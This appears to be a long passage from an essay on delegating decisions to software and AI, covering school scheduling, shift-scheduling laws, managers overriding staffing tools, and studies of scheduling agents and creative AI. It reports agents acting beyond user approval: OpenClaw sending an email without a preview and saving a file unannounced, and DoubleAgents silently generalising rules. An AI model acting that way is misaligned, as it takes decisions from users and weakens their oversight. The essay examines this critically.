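The same MIT team had already written software that planned Boston's bus routes, and the district kept it. The software chooses a stop for each child, joins the stops into routes and assigns a bus to each route. According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, the district used it for two consecutive years, cutting the bus fleet by 7% in summer 2017. K-12 Dive reported in 2019 that the team was still working with the district on transport after officials shelved the start times.

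The mathematics probably has little to do with why families reacted differently to the new routes and the new start times. A new route might move a child's stop to the next corner or add a few minutes to the ride, whereas a new start time can make a parent's job impossible. Each family also sees only its own stop, so it can't easily tell whether others did better, but the start times came out in one list that anybody could read.

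It isn't clear that families ever considered the bus software, so saying they "accepted" it may be too strong. They may not have known that the district had changed how it planned routes, and planning them was already the district's job. A lack of protest is weak evidence that people approve of a system, and better evidence that it hasn't yet done anything they object to strongly enough to protest in person.

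### Shifts that follow the customers

Shift-scheduling software starts from a forecast. Suppose a cafe expects 90 customers between 8 and 9 a.m., and each takes two minutes of a worker's time. That makes 180 minutes of work, so the cafe needs three people. If rain lowers the forecast to 60, the cafe needs two, and a manager who wants to save money will cancel somebody's shift.

According to the manual for Workday, a widely used business program, managers need only a few steps to turn a forecast into a staffing plan. They can scale the forecast up or down to allow for a season or a special event, then click a button to create the plan. The new plan can overwrite the previous one.

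Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021), in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, describe employers who schedule people for few regular hours, add shifts at the last minute, send workers home early or ask them to be on call. Software makes it easier to match staff closely to demand in these ways, though it does not force employers to do so. When fewer customers come than usual, the worker loses pay, whereas previously the shop might have paid them for the quiet hours.

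Many Americans first heard of shift-scheduling software in August 2014, when Jodi Kantor of The New York Times wrote about Jannette Navarro, a Starbucks barista in San Diego. Navarro, a single mother, usually got her software-generated schedule only a few days ahead and had to rearrange childcare around it. The next day Starbucks said it would post schedules at least a week in advance and end "clopening", in which the same worker closes a shop at night and opens it the next morning. A year later the newspaper reported that many baristas were still getting short notice and clopening shifts.

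Starbucks had responded even faster than Boston, but a promise about scheduling is much harder to verify than a school's opening time. Workers turned to city governments. In Seattle, the labour group Working Washington surveyed several hundred service workers as part of a campaign for more secure schedules, and the city commissioned its own study. Seattle's scheduling law took effect on 1 July 2017. According to the City of Seattle's *Secure Scheduling*, it covers hourly workers at shops and food businesses with at least 500 employees worldwide, and full-service restaurants must also have at least 40 locations. Employers must give two weeks' notice of schedules and pay extra for most later changes and for less than ten hours' rest between shifts.

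Fortune (2021) reported that San Francisco, New York, Chicago and Philadelphia also passed such laws, known as fair-workweek laws, and that Oregon became the first state to do so in 2017. The laws make it more expensive for an employer to act on a last-minute change in a forecast, but none of them bans scheduling software.

### What Seattle's law changed

Harknett and colleagues used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to recruit workers for surveys before the law took effect and in each of the two years after. To avoid attributing general improvements to the law, they compared workers in Seattle with workers at the same companies in 24 other metropolitan areas. Unpaid last-minute schedule changes, for example, fell by 19 percentage points in Seattle and by 6 elsewhere, so the estimated effect of the law is a 13-point reduction.

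| Problem | Seattle workers reporting it before the law | Estimated effect after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Less than two weeks' notice | 57% | −11 points |
| Last-minute change without extra pay | 70% | −13 points |
| Closing, then opening the next morning | 37% | −6 points (p = 0.09) |
| On-call shifts | 26% | −7 points (p ≤ 0.07) |
| Shift cancelled without pay | 14% | −3 points (p = 0.23) |

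Only the first two effects are clearly distinguishable from chance. The average Seattle worker started at 2.79 on a scale that counted six kinds of unpredictability and improved by 0.50.

Workers' lives seem to have improved as well. The share who slept well rose by 11 percentage points relative to the other cities, the share who were happy rose by 7, and the share who had trouble with expenses such as food, rent or medical bills fell by 10. The law had no significant effect on psychological distress.

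These gains are large for a change of half a point on a six-point scale. Harknett and colleagues also estimate that ending all six kinds of unpredictability would raise the share of workers who sleep well from 31% to 80%. That figure is hard to believe because it extrapolates so far from a modest change. Their method also attributes to the law anything else that improved life between 2017 and 2019 for Seattle's shop workers but not for similar workers elsewhere. The measured changes in notice and pay are easier to trust because the law directly required them.

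The survey also shows that asking workers only whether they are happy can miss problems with their schedules. Before the law, 76% of the Seattle workers said they were very or pretty happy, but 76% also reported last-minute schedule changes, 60% had suffered some material hardship, and only 30% slept well.

Two years after the law took effect, more than 40% of the workers it covered still got less than two weeks' notice. Enforcement seems to explain part of why results differ between places. *Fair Workweek Laws in the U.S.* (Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez, 2026) used surveys of more than 87,000 workers across the country to study the laws in Seattle, Chicago, Philadelphia, New York and Oregon. It found more notice, more rest between shifts and fewer late changes, and no sign that employers had cut wages or benefits in return. In Chicago, however, cancelled shifts and changes of timing became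 slightly more common. The share of workers with two weeks' notice rose by 25 percentage points in New York but only 5 in Philadelphia, according to a Harvard Kennedy School summary. The researchers attribute the difference to New York's strong enforcement and high penalties.

Workers can get their schedules earlier without gaining a say in them. *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules* uses records from seven retail chains in Los Angeles rather than workers' memories. After the city's law took effect, the share of shifts with less than 14 days' notice fell from 49.9% to 34.8%, and average notice rose by 1.31 days. Workers could plan further ahead, but their start times and weekly hours did not become more consistent.

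Fair Workweek laws aim to give workers more than advance notice of their schedules. Lambert and Henly (2025), in *U.S. workers' and managers' experiences with Fair Workweek laws can inform enforcement*, list employees' control over their schedules among the goals, and some provisions offer workers input into when they work. But Lambert and Henly also note that the laws have not improved schedules under every provision or for every worker. Employers still set the schedules, and the clearest gains are in how early they do so.

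### Managers who overrule the software

Store managers, unlike their staff, can usually change the schedule that the software proposes. There are few reliable figures on how often they do so, but firms that sell the software treat it as a familiar problem. *Why Your Best Managers Ignore Your Scheduling System*, from the vendor Fourth, for instance, advises companies to find out where managers have stopped trusting the system before trying to make them comply.

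Some of these managers are right to interfere. In *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, Kwon (2024), with Ananth Raman and Jorge Tamayo, examines how managers can raise a store's productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. Another chapter of the dissertation suggests one possible reason. Irregular shifts may match staff to customers more closely, but they can also lead to lateness and absences. A manager who knows that a particular cashier can't reliably get in by six may produce a better schedule than a program that counts her as available.

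Evidence from outside shift scheduling shows that overrides can also do harm. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) found that when a car-parts retailer let managers overrule its software, their overrides significantly reduced profits, though the effect depended on how long a product had been on the market. Yet in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, a large experiment at a spare-parts chain, people who adjusted an inventory algorithm's forecast inputs raised profits by 4.92% on average.

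One possible explanation is that people often know something about demand that the software doesn't, but are worse than the software at using that knowledge to plan. A cafe manager may know that there is a street festival on Saturday without being good at fitting 15 people's shifts around it. If the same is true of scheduling in general, it would make sense for companies to let managers correct the forecast but be more cautious about letting them change the schedule. Two experiments with car parts aren't enough to establish that, however, and scheduling also involves workers' preferences about when they work.

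Managers may also override software for worse reasons, such as algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than people. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern. When forecasts were poor, managers made larger adjustments if they believed the forecasts came from an AI system rather than a traditional model, although the two performed identically.

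### Amazon's plan to limit overrides

In 2026, Amazon was testing software that recommends how many warehouse workers to put in each area. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, which summarises a Business Insider investigation, describes managers who repeatedly used their right to override the recommendations. They said the software took people away from areas that urgently needed them and did not account for differences in workers' skills.

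A fuller Chinese summary, IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), adds details from internal documents and messages. Some managers asked engineers to switch the automation off. Amazon acknowledged in one document that some warehouses had more staff than the plan allowed, and that people had hidden hours by editing time records. According to another document, good recommendations were not enough without a system to enforce them, and planners made enforcement the goal for 2026. Amazon expected to save hundreds of millions of dollars a year if it used the software fully.

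Unlike the pilots who shut down a healthy engine because of a false alarm, these managers did not defer to the machine, even when their employer wanted them to. They had two advantages over the pilots: they could see the results of a bad recommendation on the warehouse floor, and they had used the same software many times. They also had a reason to ignore the software, because a manager whose area falls behind will get the blame, while the cost of two extra workers may be somebody else's concern.

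Amazon disputes this account. A spokesperson said that managers still make the final staffing decisions, that the company was testing the software at only a few sites, and that the documents reflected early observations which did not describe the current system. That may be so. The planners still had a reasonable argument for enforcement, because nobody can tell how accurate the recommendations are if managers keep changing them. A trial could measure their accuracy by enforcing them at some randomly chosen sites for a limited time. Permanent enforcement would go much further, because managers would keep their job titles but lose a decision they had been making every shift, on the grounds that they changed the recommendations too often.

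### Nurses and staffing scores

Hospital nurses have objected more directly to software that replaces their judgment. Some American hospitals plan staffing with programs that use patients' electronic records to score how much care each patient needs. In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, about two-thirds of the nurses who worked with such scores said the scores did not match their own assessments. The union campaigns against these systems, so it has a stake in the result, and a mismatch does not show who was right. But a nurse can see that a patient is frightened or that a family needs something explained, which the record may not mention.

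In January 2026 nearly 15,000 nurses in New York City went on strike. Their demands included safeguards on AI, pay, staffing and protection from violence. Their union said the contracts that ended the strike included AI safeguards. General safeguards may do less for a nurse on a busy ward than a fixed minimum number of nurses per patient, which California has required by law since 2004. Like Seattle's law on shifts, such a minimum limits what any staffing program can do, even though it doesn't mention software.

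### Whether suddenness explains the resistance

The Boston case suggests that people may resist a change when it is sudden, visible, burdensome to them and traceable to someone who can reverse it. The start times had all four features. The same team planned the bus routes in the same district, but the routes placed little burden on most families and nobody could compare them at a glance. This contrast supports the explanation, though it can't separate the effect of burden from the effect of visibility.

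The other cases suggest that suddenness matters less than it seems to. Shop workers organised against a practice that had spread over years, and Amazon's managers overrode software they dealt with daily. In both cases the problems recurred every week or every shift, which gave people repeated reasons to object. Their options for responding varied more. An Amazon manager could change a staffing level at once, and parents could put pressure on one superintendent. A barista could complain to her store manager, but the manager might be working within a labour budget from head office, so workers needed a law and inspectors to enforce it.

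All of these cases reached journalists, unions or researchers because somebody objected. Many other schools and shops must have adopted scheduling software without a dispute, and some of the people affected may have been worse off without knowing why. A proper test would need to include those schools and shops.

Boston could have moved the Henderson's start time five minutes earlier each month, reaching 7:15 after 15 months. Lucy Karp's family would still have had to fit the same two hours of preparation in before school, but parents would never have seen the full 75-minute change announced at once. Some would probably have complained by the second winter, but each month they would have been asking to undo only a five-minute change.

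## A university organiser's scheduling agent

Unlike the parents in Boston and the baristas in Seattle, someone who organises a university seminar series can choose her own scheduling software, rewrite its rules and refuse any email it proposes. If people can keep control of their decisions while software does the work, they are likely to do so here. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a scheduling agent they built at Columbia University and how people's feelings about it changed as they got used to it.

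Arranging speakers takes some tact. They are usually doing the organiser a favour, so she can't just send them a link and tell them to pick a time. She has to invite them, chase those who don't reply and settle clashes without offending anyone, and she can't take back a sent email.

### One run of the agent

Long and colleagues illustrate the system with an invented PhD student, Lee, who needs four speakers for four dates between September and December. He gives the agent the names and addresses of two professors and two students, along with some old emails so it can copy his style. He also looks through a list of ready-made rules and finds them reasonable. One is to stop contacting anyone who has ignored three emails. Another is to press people who offer few dates, because "They will probably reply more if you beg."

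Lee starts with a simulation, in which AI-generated speakers answer his emails and a day passes in a minute or two. Each simulated day, the agent checks who has replied and which dates are open, picks the rules that apply, and proposes a plan with its reasons. Its first plan is to ask all four speakers when they are free. Lee has no clear strategy, so he approves it. The agent then drafts four emails. Lee corrects the date format in the first and adds that his advisor recommended the speaker. The next draft already uses his date format.

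Professor Lucy Tran then asks whether she can give her talk over Zoom. No rule covers this, so the agent asks Lee, who types "Zoom is allowed." The agent drafts a reply for him to approve and turns his answer into a standing rule. If one of the students later makes the same request, the agent will not need to ask him again.

This saves Lee from answering the same question twice, but he was thinking about one professor when he answered, and the rule covers everybody. He might want a student from down the corridor to come in person, and he would now have to remember that when he approves the agent's reply. Each answer also removes a future question, so the agent asks less over time, although Lee never tells it to.

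He is still better off than Ines, because the rules are in a panel where he can read, change or delete them. But the agent also learns from his edits without asking him, which is more like what her assistant did in June.

### Ten people and three real events

Long and colleagues had ten people from their university community use the agent for 40 minutes on each of two consecutive days, with simulated speakers. The participants were 21 to 30 years old and all used generative AI daily. They rated their comfort on a seven-point scale before the first session and after each one.

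Participants' comfort with letting the agent plan rose from about 5 to 6.5, and with letting it draft emails from about 5.7 to 6.8. Their comfort with letting it both draft and send emails stayed lower, rising from about 3 to 4.3. Their comfort with letting it send emails that clear up a misunderstanding hardly changed. One participant wanted to double-check these emails because the plan and the rules don't usually cover them.

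In a questionnaire, participants' ratings of how much they felt they relied on the agent rose from 4.90 on the first day to 5.75 on the second (p = 0.02). Their ratings of the effort involved fell from 3.20 to 1.88, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). The researchers also logged participants' edits, rejections and requests for new drafts, which would be better evidence of what people did, but they report only the ratings.

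Two PhD students then used the agent to organise real events. One arranged two seminar series, inviting 10 speakers over seven days in August 2025 and 11 over twelve days in early 2026. The other invited six people to a workshop panel over four days. Both students had first spent at least two hours in simulation, and both liked the agent. The seminar organiser said it had saved a lot of time, but went back to the simulation to prepare for the second series because "real life is super complex."

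The organisers had to approve every action, so these trials can't show whether they would have let the agent act without their approval. Long and colleagues say the accumulated rules and templates reduced how much the organisers reviewed. It would help to know whether they reviewed less because there was less to correct.

### Well-founded trust or fading vigilance

Participants' trust in the agent may have been well founded, because they were selective about what they let it do. They became comfortable with planning and drafting, where they could see what the agent produced, but stayed wary of letting it send messages. One said they would intervene more at first and let the agent act alone once it had proved consistent. Another made fewer edits on the second day because the drafts had come closer to their style.

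Other comments are less reassuring. One participant skimmed the rest of the interface because the agent flagged anything it was unsure about. The flagging tool was right 93% of the time in tests on 100 messages, and someone who skims is likely to make an omission error if it misses a problem. Another participant skimmed a speaker's reply and thought everything was settled until a flag showed otherwise. This person had stopped reading closely within two short sessions.

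Half of the participants also had little or no experience coordinating people, so they may have been poor judges of how well the agent did it.

Both readings can be true at once. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in a share $e$ of its emails and the organiser catches a share $c$ of those mistakes. The share of emails that go out with a mistake is then

$$e(1-c)$$

To use invented numbers, if the agent gets 10% of emails wrong in the first week and the organiser catches 90% of the mistakes, one email in 100 goes out wrong. If the agent improves to 4% but she now catches only 40% of the mistakes, 2.4 emails in 100 go out wrong. She is right to think the agent has improved, but her speakers receive more than twice as many mistakes. She may decide the hours saved are worth it, but only if she knows that more mistakes are getting through.

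To tell the two readings apart, researchers need to know how accurate the agent really is. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) scripted an AI's answers so that it was right 30% of the time at spotting grammar errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. The 240 participants did ten rounds of each task. In each round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

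The participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would require. They also carried their impressions into unrelated tasks. When their final estimate in one task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate in the next was about 3 points higher. An organiser who admires the agent's emails may therefore trust it too readily to sort out a double booking. She would also get much less feedback than these participants, who learned the correct answer every time.

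A similar experiment with a scheduling agent could plant mistakes in its drafts, such as a wrong date or a slot that is already taken. One group would use an agent that makes fewer mistakes each week, and another would use an agent that doesn't improve. If, after two months, only the people with the improving agent check less, their trust is well founded. If both groups check less and catch a smaller share of the planted mistakes, people are becoming less vigilant as they get used to the agent. Timing how long people spend on each draft would not be enough, because people read faster with practice.

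That would still miss the problem with the Zoom rule, which involves no mistake. To detect it, researchers could occasionally ask an organiser to decide a case before she sees the agent's proposal, then compare her decision with the result of applying the standing rules. If the two differ more and more often, the rules no longer match what she wants.

### Regret about quality and regret about authority

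Wariness about sending also appears in *Assistant or Actor?*, where 20 computer science students used the general-purpose agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. They gave these average ratings out of 5:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanting the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
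| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check files before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students named this as the riskiest part of the task. The researchers call their reaction "delegation regret". A student may regret that the email was badly worded, or may think the email is fine but regret that the agent exceeded its authority by not asking first. A more capable model might fix the wording, but students would still need a preview and a button to approve the email before it is sent.

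The students did seem to feel the second kind, since most of them thought the email was adequate or good. But the email also got the lowest rating for success, so its quality may explain part of the drop in trust. The agent hadn't clearly exceeded its authority either, because the task was to have it draft and send the email. One student admitted telling it to send the email but still thought something should have stopped it until a person had reviewed the text. This student apparently wanted to keep the final decision despite having given it to the agent.

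All the students also did the tasks in the same order and used a version of the agent without a preview. A cleaner test would use the same email for everyone and show a preview to a randomly chosen half.

This selectiveness is compatible with what Biswas and colleagues found about impressions carrying over, because someone can think an agent is generally competent and still want to read an email before it goes to her professor.

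In the scheduling task, the agent divided two days among a club meeting, a work shift, exam preparation and three assignments. These are decisions about how to spend one's time, like those Ines gave up, but the students felt little need to approve them. That was reasonable, because they could ignore a schedule they disliked. Eight of the 20 were surprised, however, by a file that the agent had saved without telling them. An unexpected event caught their attention, and gradual drift produces few such events.

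Once the email was sent, nobody could take it back. Afterwards, none of the students ruled out using the agent, though nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks.

### What people want to hand over

People in surveys seem to want less control over scheduling than the students wanted over email. Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each considered nine of 45 tasks and rated how much of each an AI should do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). The average was 2.40 for travel and 2.37 for communication, which included scheduling appointments, but 1.51 for mental health and emotional support.

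Those who wanted any help from AI also described how it should do the task. In 76.8% of the answers about scheduling appointments, people asked the AI to carry out the work itself. One person wanted it to ask before confirming anything. Across all the tasks, people explicitly kept a right to review, approve or overrule in only 8.8% of answers.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an AI to do much of the work while they stay involved or keep the final say. The 8.8% figure is rather weak support for the claim about the final say, but people may not write down what they take for granted, and the scenarios were hypothetical. The students had just watched an email go out without their approval, which probably made them think harder about approval than a survey question would.

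People who had already used AI for a task wanted somewhat more of it automated, by 0.16 points after the researchers adjusted for trust and other factors. Using AI may make people more comfortable with delegating, but people who like the idea of automating a task are also more likely to have tried it, and a survey taken once can't separate the two. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less automation. That worry probably matters more to comic artists than to people booking a dentist appointment.

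### How little control is enough

Algorithm aversion is one reason to expect people to take decisions back. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, compare two drivers who leave their usual route and arrive 20 minutes late. The driver who followed his own hunch shrugs off the delay, while the one who followed her GPS becomes reluctant to use it again.

In the researchers' experiments, people predicted outcomes such as how well business students had done on their course. They then chose whether a statistical model's predictions or a person's, usually their own, would determine their bonus. Those who had first seen how the model's predictions compared with the real results were less likely to choose the model, even if they had seen it do better than the person.

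People do not avoid algorithms in general. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people can give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person, and most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants chose the model when they knew nothing about how it had performed. People become averse to an algorithm when they see it make mistakes, and an organiser may see few of her agent's mistakes. A speaker who finds the third reminder pushy may decline without telling her why. DoubleAgents also stops to ask when it detects something unfamiliar, so many potential mistakes reach the organiser as sensible questions. This gave at least one participant more reason to trust it.

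Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey then looked for a way to overcome this aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), they asked people to predict high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test, and told everyone that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Given a choice between the model's predictions and their own, 32% of people chose the model's when they had to use them unchanged, and 76% did when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

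A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how far participants could adjust the model's predictions. Among those who could not adjust them at all, 47% chose to use the model instead of making their own predictions, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% of those allowed adjustments of up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. An adjustment of 2 percentiles could not have brought the average error below 15.5, even if it was always in the right direction. Yet allowing this small adjustment led about a fifth of the participants to give up making their own predictions.

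In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could adjust the model were more satisfied after using it, and thought better of it, than people who couldn't. But those who could adjust it by only 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those who could change it freely. So a little control seems to remove much of the discomfort without restoring much authority.

In these experiments that was a good thing, because the model predicted better than people did and those who used it earned more. But many scheduling questions, such as whether a student may speak on Zoom, have no correct answer apart from what the organiser wants, so better predictions can't make up for losing her say over them.

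DoubleAgents doesn't limit its users to small changes, so Lee could throw out the whole plan. But people may not use this freedom much. In the first experiment, some participants saw the model's prediction and could change it as much as they liked. Their final predictions were 8.18 percentiles away from the model's on average, compared with 18.66 for people who made theirs without seeing it. Dietvorst and colleagues think seeing the model's number first anchored people to it. Lee also saw the agent's plan before he had one of his own.

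An experiment could test this with a scheduling agent. One group of organisers would control only the wording of the agent's emails, while another would also decide who gets which date and when to chase people. If both groups were equally satisfied, satisfaction would be very weak evidence of whether an organiser still runs her seminar.

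## Comic artists drafting with generative AI

The people who tested the scheduling agent were more comfortable with it by the second day. Most comic authors who drafted with generative AI became less comfortable with it and planned to hand over less in future. One reason may be that decisions are most of what an author contributes. Someone who lets software pick a meeting time still has the meeting, but it is less clear what an author contributes if software chooses her plot and draws her heroine.

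Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I'm not thinking anymore, just following the path*, recruited 16 digital comic artists. All had published at least one comic online and had tried generative AI before, and 12 had been making comics for one to three years. Each artist first drafted a story about school with the chatbot ChatGPT 3.5, then used it to work out the main character's appearance, and then had the image generator Midjourney draw the character. They had ten minutes for each of the first two steps and 15 for the drawing, but could stop early or ask for more time.

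### How much they delegated

After each step, the authors explained how they had used the AI and how they would use it for that step in future. Kim and colleagues placed both answers on a five-level scale:

| Level | What the author does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Accepts everything the AI writes, designs or draws | Entrustment |
| High | Changes it slightly | Entrustment |
| Middle | Reworks the AI's suggestions to fit her own idea | Collaboration |
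| Low | Uses the AI only to evaluate her own idea | Independence |
| No | Does the work herself, without AI | Independence |

In every step, at least half of the authors delegated at the full or high level.

Sixteen authors and three steps make 48 cases. In 28 of them (58.33%), the author planned a different level of delegation for the future from the one she had just used. Of those changes, 23 (82.14%) were towards less delegation and five towards more. Authors therefore wanted to take something back in slightly under half of all cases.

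The paper's abstract says that about 60% of the comic authors adjusted their delegation, but the underlying figure of 58.33% is a share of cases, and each author supplied three cases. The 23 reductions could have come from as few as eight authors or from all 16.

Some of the reductions were large. In nine cases, an author who had accepted the AI's work with few or no changes planned to use it only for evaluating her own ideas, or not at all. But the authors had used AI after the researchers gave them a tutorial and asked them to use it, while their plans describe what they would do if left to themselves. An author who has always written her own stories would show a large reduction just by planning to keep doing so.

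### Why they wanted to delegate less

Ten authors spoke of losing agency. They felt they had stopped thinking for themselves and were following whatever the AI produced. One of them, P13, called this "convenient, but also uncomfortable" and wondered whether an author was needed at all. P13 had noticed the influence, disliked it and wanted to do something about it, which is consistent with discomfort alerting people to AI's influence and prompting them to act.

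Ten authors also complained that the AI's ideas were unoriginal, and 13 complained about the time and effort it took to reword prompts until the output matched what they wanted. Many authors must have given more than one reason, since at most three of the 16 can have mentioned lost agency without also complaining about prompts. P5 preferred drawing by hand because it was more convenient than typing out every detail, and might choose differently if the AI needed less explanation.

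Authors who delegate a lot can be busy giving instructions and still feel that they aren't creating anything. In the drawing step, those in the entrustment group entered prompts or pressed buttons about 11 times on average, compared with about six times for the most independent authors.

Kim and colleagues also looked for overtrust, where an author relied on the AI more than her own assessment of its output justified. They found seven cases in the storyline step and four in character design. In six of these 11 cases, the author planned to delegate less, which is hardly more than the rate in all 48 cases. Overtrust therefore doesn't seem to have made authors much more likely to plan to delegate less, although the numbers are very small.

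All these plans were also easy to make. The artists were working on a set topic instead of their own comics, with no editor waiting for pages and no client asking why a competitor was faster. Kim and colleagues did not check later whether any of the artists had kept to their plans.

### When the drafts improve

The comic authors used the versions of ChatGPT and Midjourney available around 2023, which newer models have since replaced. If better models produce more original ideas and need less prompting, two of the authors' three main complaints will weaken. The third, lost agency, would remain and could get worse, because an author has less reason to change a draft she admires.

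An author may also think her draft is original when it resembles other people's. *FocusGen* (2026), a paper about a tool for visual designers, cites Doshi and Hauser's finding that access to a language model improved individuals' creative output but made ideas more alike across users. Two of the comic authors worried that their work would overlap with other users'. But each author sees only her own draft, so she might not notice a resemblance until a reader pointed it out.

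People can also misjudge what has influenced their work. Design fixation means sticking to ideas one has already seen, often without realising it. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 60 people with some experience of visual design to sketch as many characters for a kind, caring chatbot as they could in 20 minutes. Everyone first saw an example, a cute robot with 14 distinctive features. A third then worked unaided, a third could use Google's image search, and a third could use Midjourney.

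Two raters who did not know the purpose of the experiment counted how many of the robot's 14 features reappeared in each sketch. Based on the researchers' statistical model, a typical sketch repeated about 3.3 features in the unaided group, 4.6 with image search and 4.9 with Midjourney. Both aids therefore seem to have kept people closer to the example, but the gap between them is too small to show that AI is worse than image search. The Midjourney group's ideas were also slightly less original than the unaided group's, though Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call the difference negligible.

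Participants seem to have carried the example into their prompts. More than half of the 117 prompts mentioned a robot or chatbot, and 44% of the images that Midjourney returned were humanoid robots similar to the example. Some participants avoided the robot but fixated on something else, which the researchers call fixation displacement. One typed "goddess" and then drew three similar women's faces, all resembling the pictures on the screen.

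Participants said they had tried to avoid copying the example, but their sketches contained many of its features. Some realised they were copying the AI's images, and one described copying them and then tweaking the result. People may therefore notice what they borrow from a picture in front of them but miss an influence that came earlier, through the prompt. They may also enjoy the process. *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (2026) cites research in which people rated AI-generated images as more inspiring, enjoyable and useful than conventional image search.

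### Whether more control helps

If lost agency is the lasting complaint, giving people more control over the AI is an obvious remedy. Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Who Owns Creativity and Who Does the Work?* with 54 researchers, most of them PhD students, who each spent 35 to 40 minutes developing a research proposal. One AI agent suggested ideas, another wrote the proposal and a third criticised it.

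Liu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three levels of control. People at the lowest level supplied keywords, chose and adjusted an idea, and left the rest to the agents. People at the middle level could also select the literature, tell the writing agent how to revise each section, and choose among suggested improvements. Only people at the highest level could edit the text directly and respond to the agents' criticisms.

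Participants' ratings of how well the system supported their creativity averaged 59.7 out of 100 with low control, 53.1 with medium and 63.2 with high. Their ratings of effort stayed between 50 and 53. None of these differences was statistically significant. But Liu and colleagues had calculated they needed 160 people to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit from control.

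People's level of control did not determine whose work they considered the proposal to be. Of the 51 people whose answers the researchers analysed, eight called it human work, 16 called it AI work and 27 called it co-created. One person with the highest level of control gave the AI 80% of the credit because it had supplied all the technical details, while another with the lowest level claimed 90% of the idea.

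In interviews, participants said their effort moved from having ideas to verifying them. They had to check citations and judge methods they had not chosen. One couldn't tell whether the type of network analysis the agents proposed would suit the research question. Another described adopting "a reviewer mindset". A third found it easy to accept what the system generated as true, and felt a loss of agency from not having worked through the reasoning. This complaint is close to P13's, although the third participant had the highest level of control and could edit every sentence.

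No group wrote a proposal without AI, so the only evidence for a shift from ideating to verifying is people's impressions of how they normally work. The shift is still plausible, and it would leave researchers, like Bainbridge's operators, checking work they had little part in. One participant warned of "cognitive erosion", or deskilling that goes unnoticed.

*To Use or to Refuse?* (2025) describes a team of engineering students who found a more promising way to stay involved. They gave the same design prompt to four language models and reviewed the answers together. When the answers differ, people have to choose between them, whereas a single polished draft is easy to just approve.

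Developers can also try to improve the feeling of control directly. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) describes a test of a creative tool in which participants rated their sense of agency, ownership, control and authorship. The researchers told them beforehand that the study was about the tool's effect on their sense of agency, which may have influenced the ratings. Even without that problem, the ratings would measure only how much control people felt they had.

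### When people doubt themselves instead

People who feel uncomfortable may still not take decisions back from an AI if they blame themselves for what went wrong. Some evidence for this comes from engineering. In *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021) studied teams working with a deep-learning AI and abruptly changed the design problem partway through. The AI improved the results of low-performing teams before the change, but it hurt high-performing teams both before and after it.

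Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, which summarises research on teams designing truss bridges, attributes the harm to cognitive overload and misplaced confidence. It reports that high-performing teams experienced an "illusion of success". In related research on decision-making, people often blamed themselves for the AI's poor performance, which damaged their confidence and led them to keep relying on its bad advice. Any discomfort they felt made them less likely to overrule the AI.

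AI does not always have this effect on design teams. *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* (2022) reports that teams with AI performed better, adapted better to disruptions and explored a wider range of solutions. It concludes that AI lets people "think more and act less". Both studies predate ChatGPT, so they are only a loose guide to how a comic author would respond to it.

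Newer tools may cause similar self-doubt. *Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026) describes an experiment in which people's general confidence in their own creativity fell when they revised a building design with generative AI, but tended to rise among those who revised theirs without it. An author who concludes that she was never very inventive may feel less reactance and be less inclined to go back to deciding her plots herself.

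### Painters followed for five years

Unlike the comic authors, some Chinese digital painters have told researchers how their attitudes and working methods changed over several years. For *Where Does the Human End?*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed painters annually from 2021 to 2025. They started with 17 painters, including 11 professionals, and interviewed 14 in the final year.

In 2022, many of the painters dismissed AI images as soulless or as collages, and one considered it theft for AI to use her drawings without permission. Over the next two years, several began using AI anyway, for backgrounds, colour schemes and rough sketches to show clients. P10 felt out of touch in 2022 because colleagues kept sharing AI drafts. By 2024, P10 saw no choice, since AI could finish in a minute what took ten days by hand. "I still stubbornly believe my work looks better, but that doesn't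 matter," P10 said.

The painters were strongly uncomfortable at first, but professionals still delegated to AI once they were under pressure from deadlines and colleagues. Hobbyists were freer to refuse.

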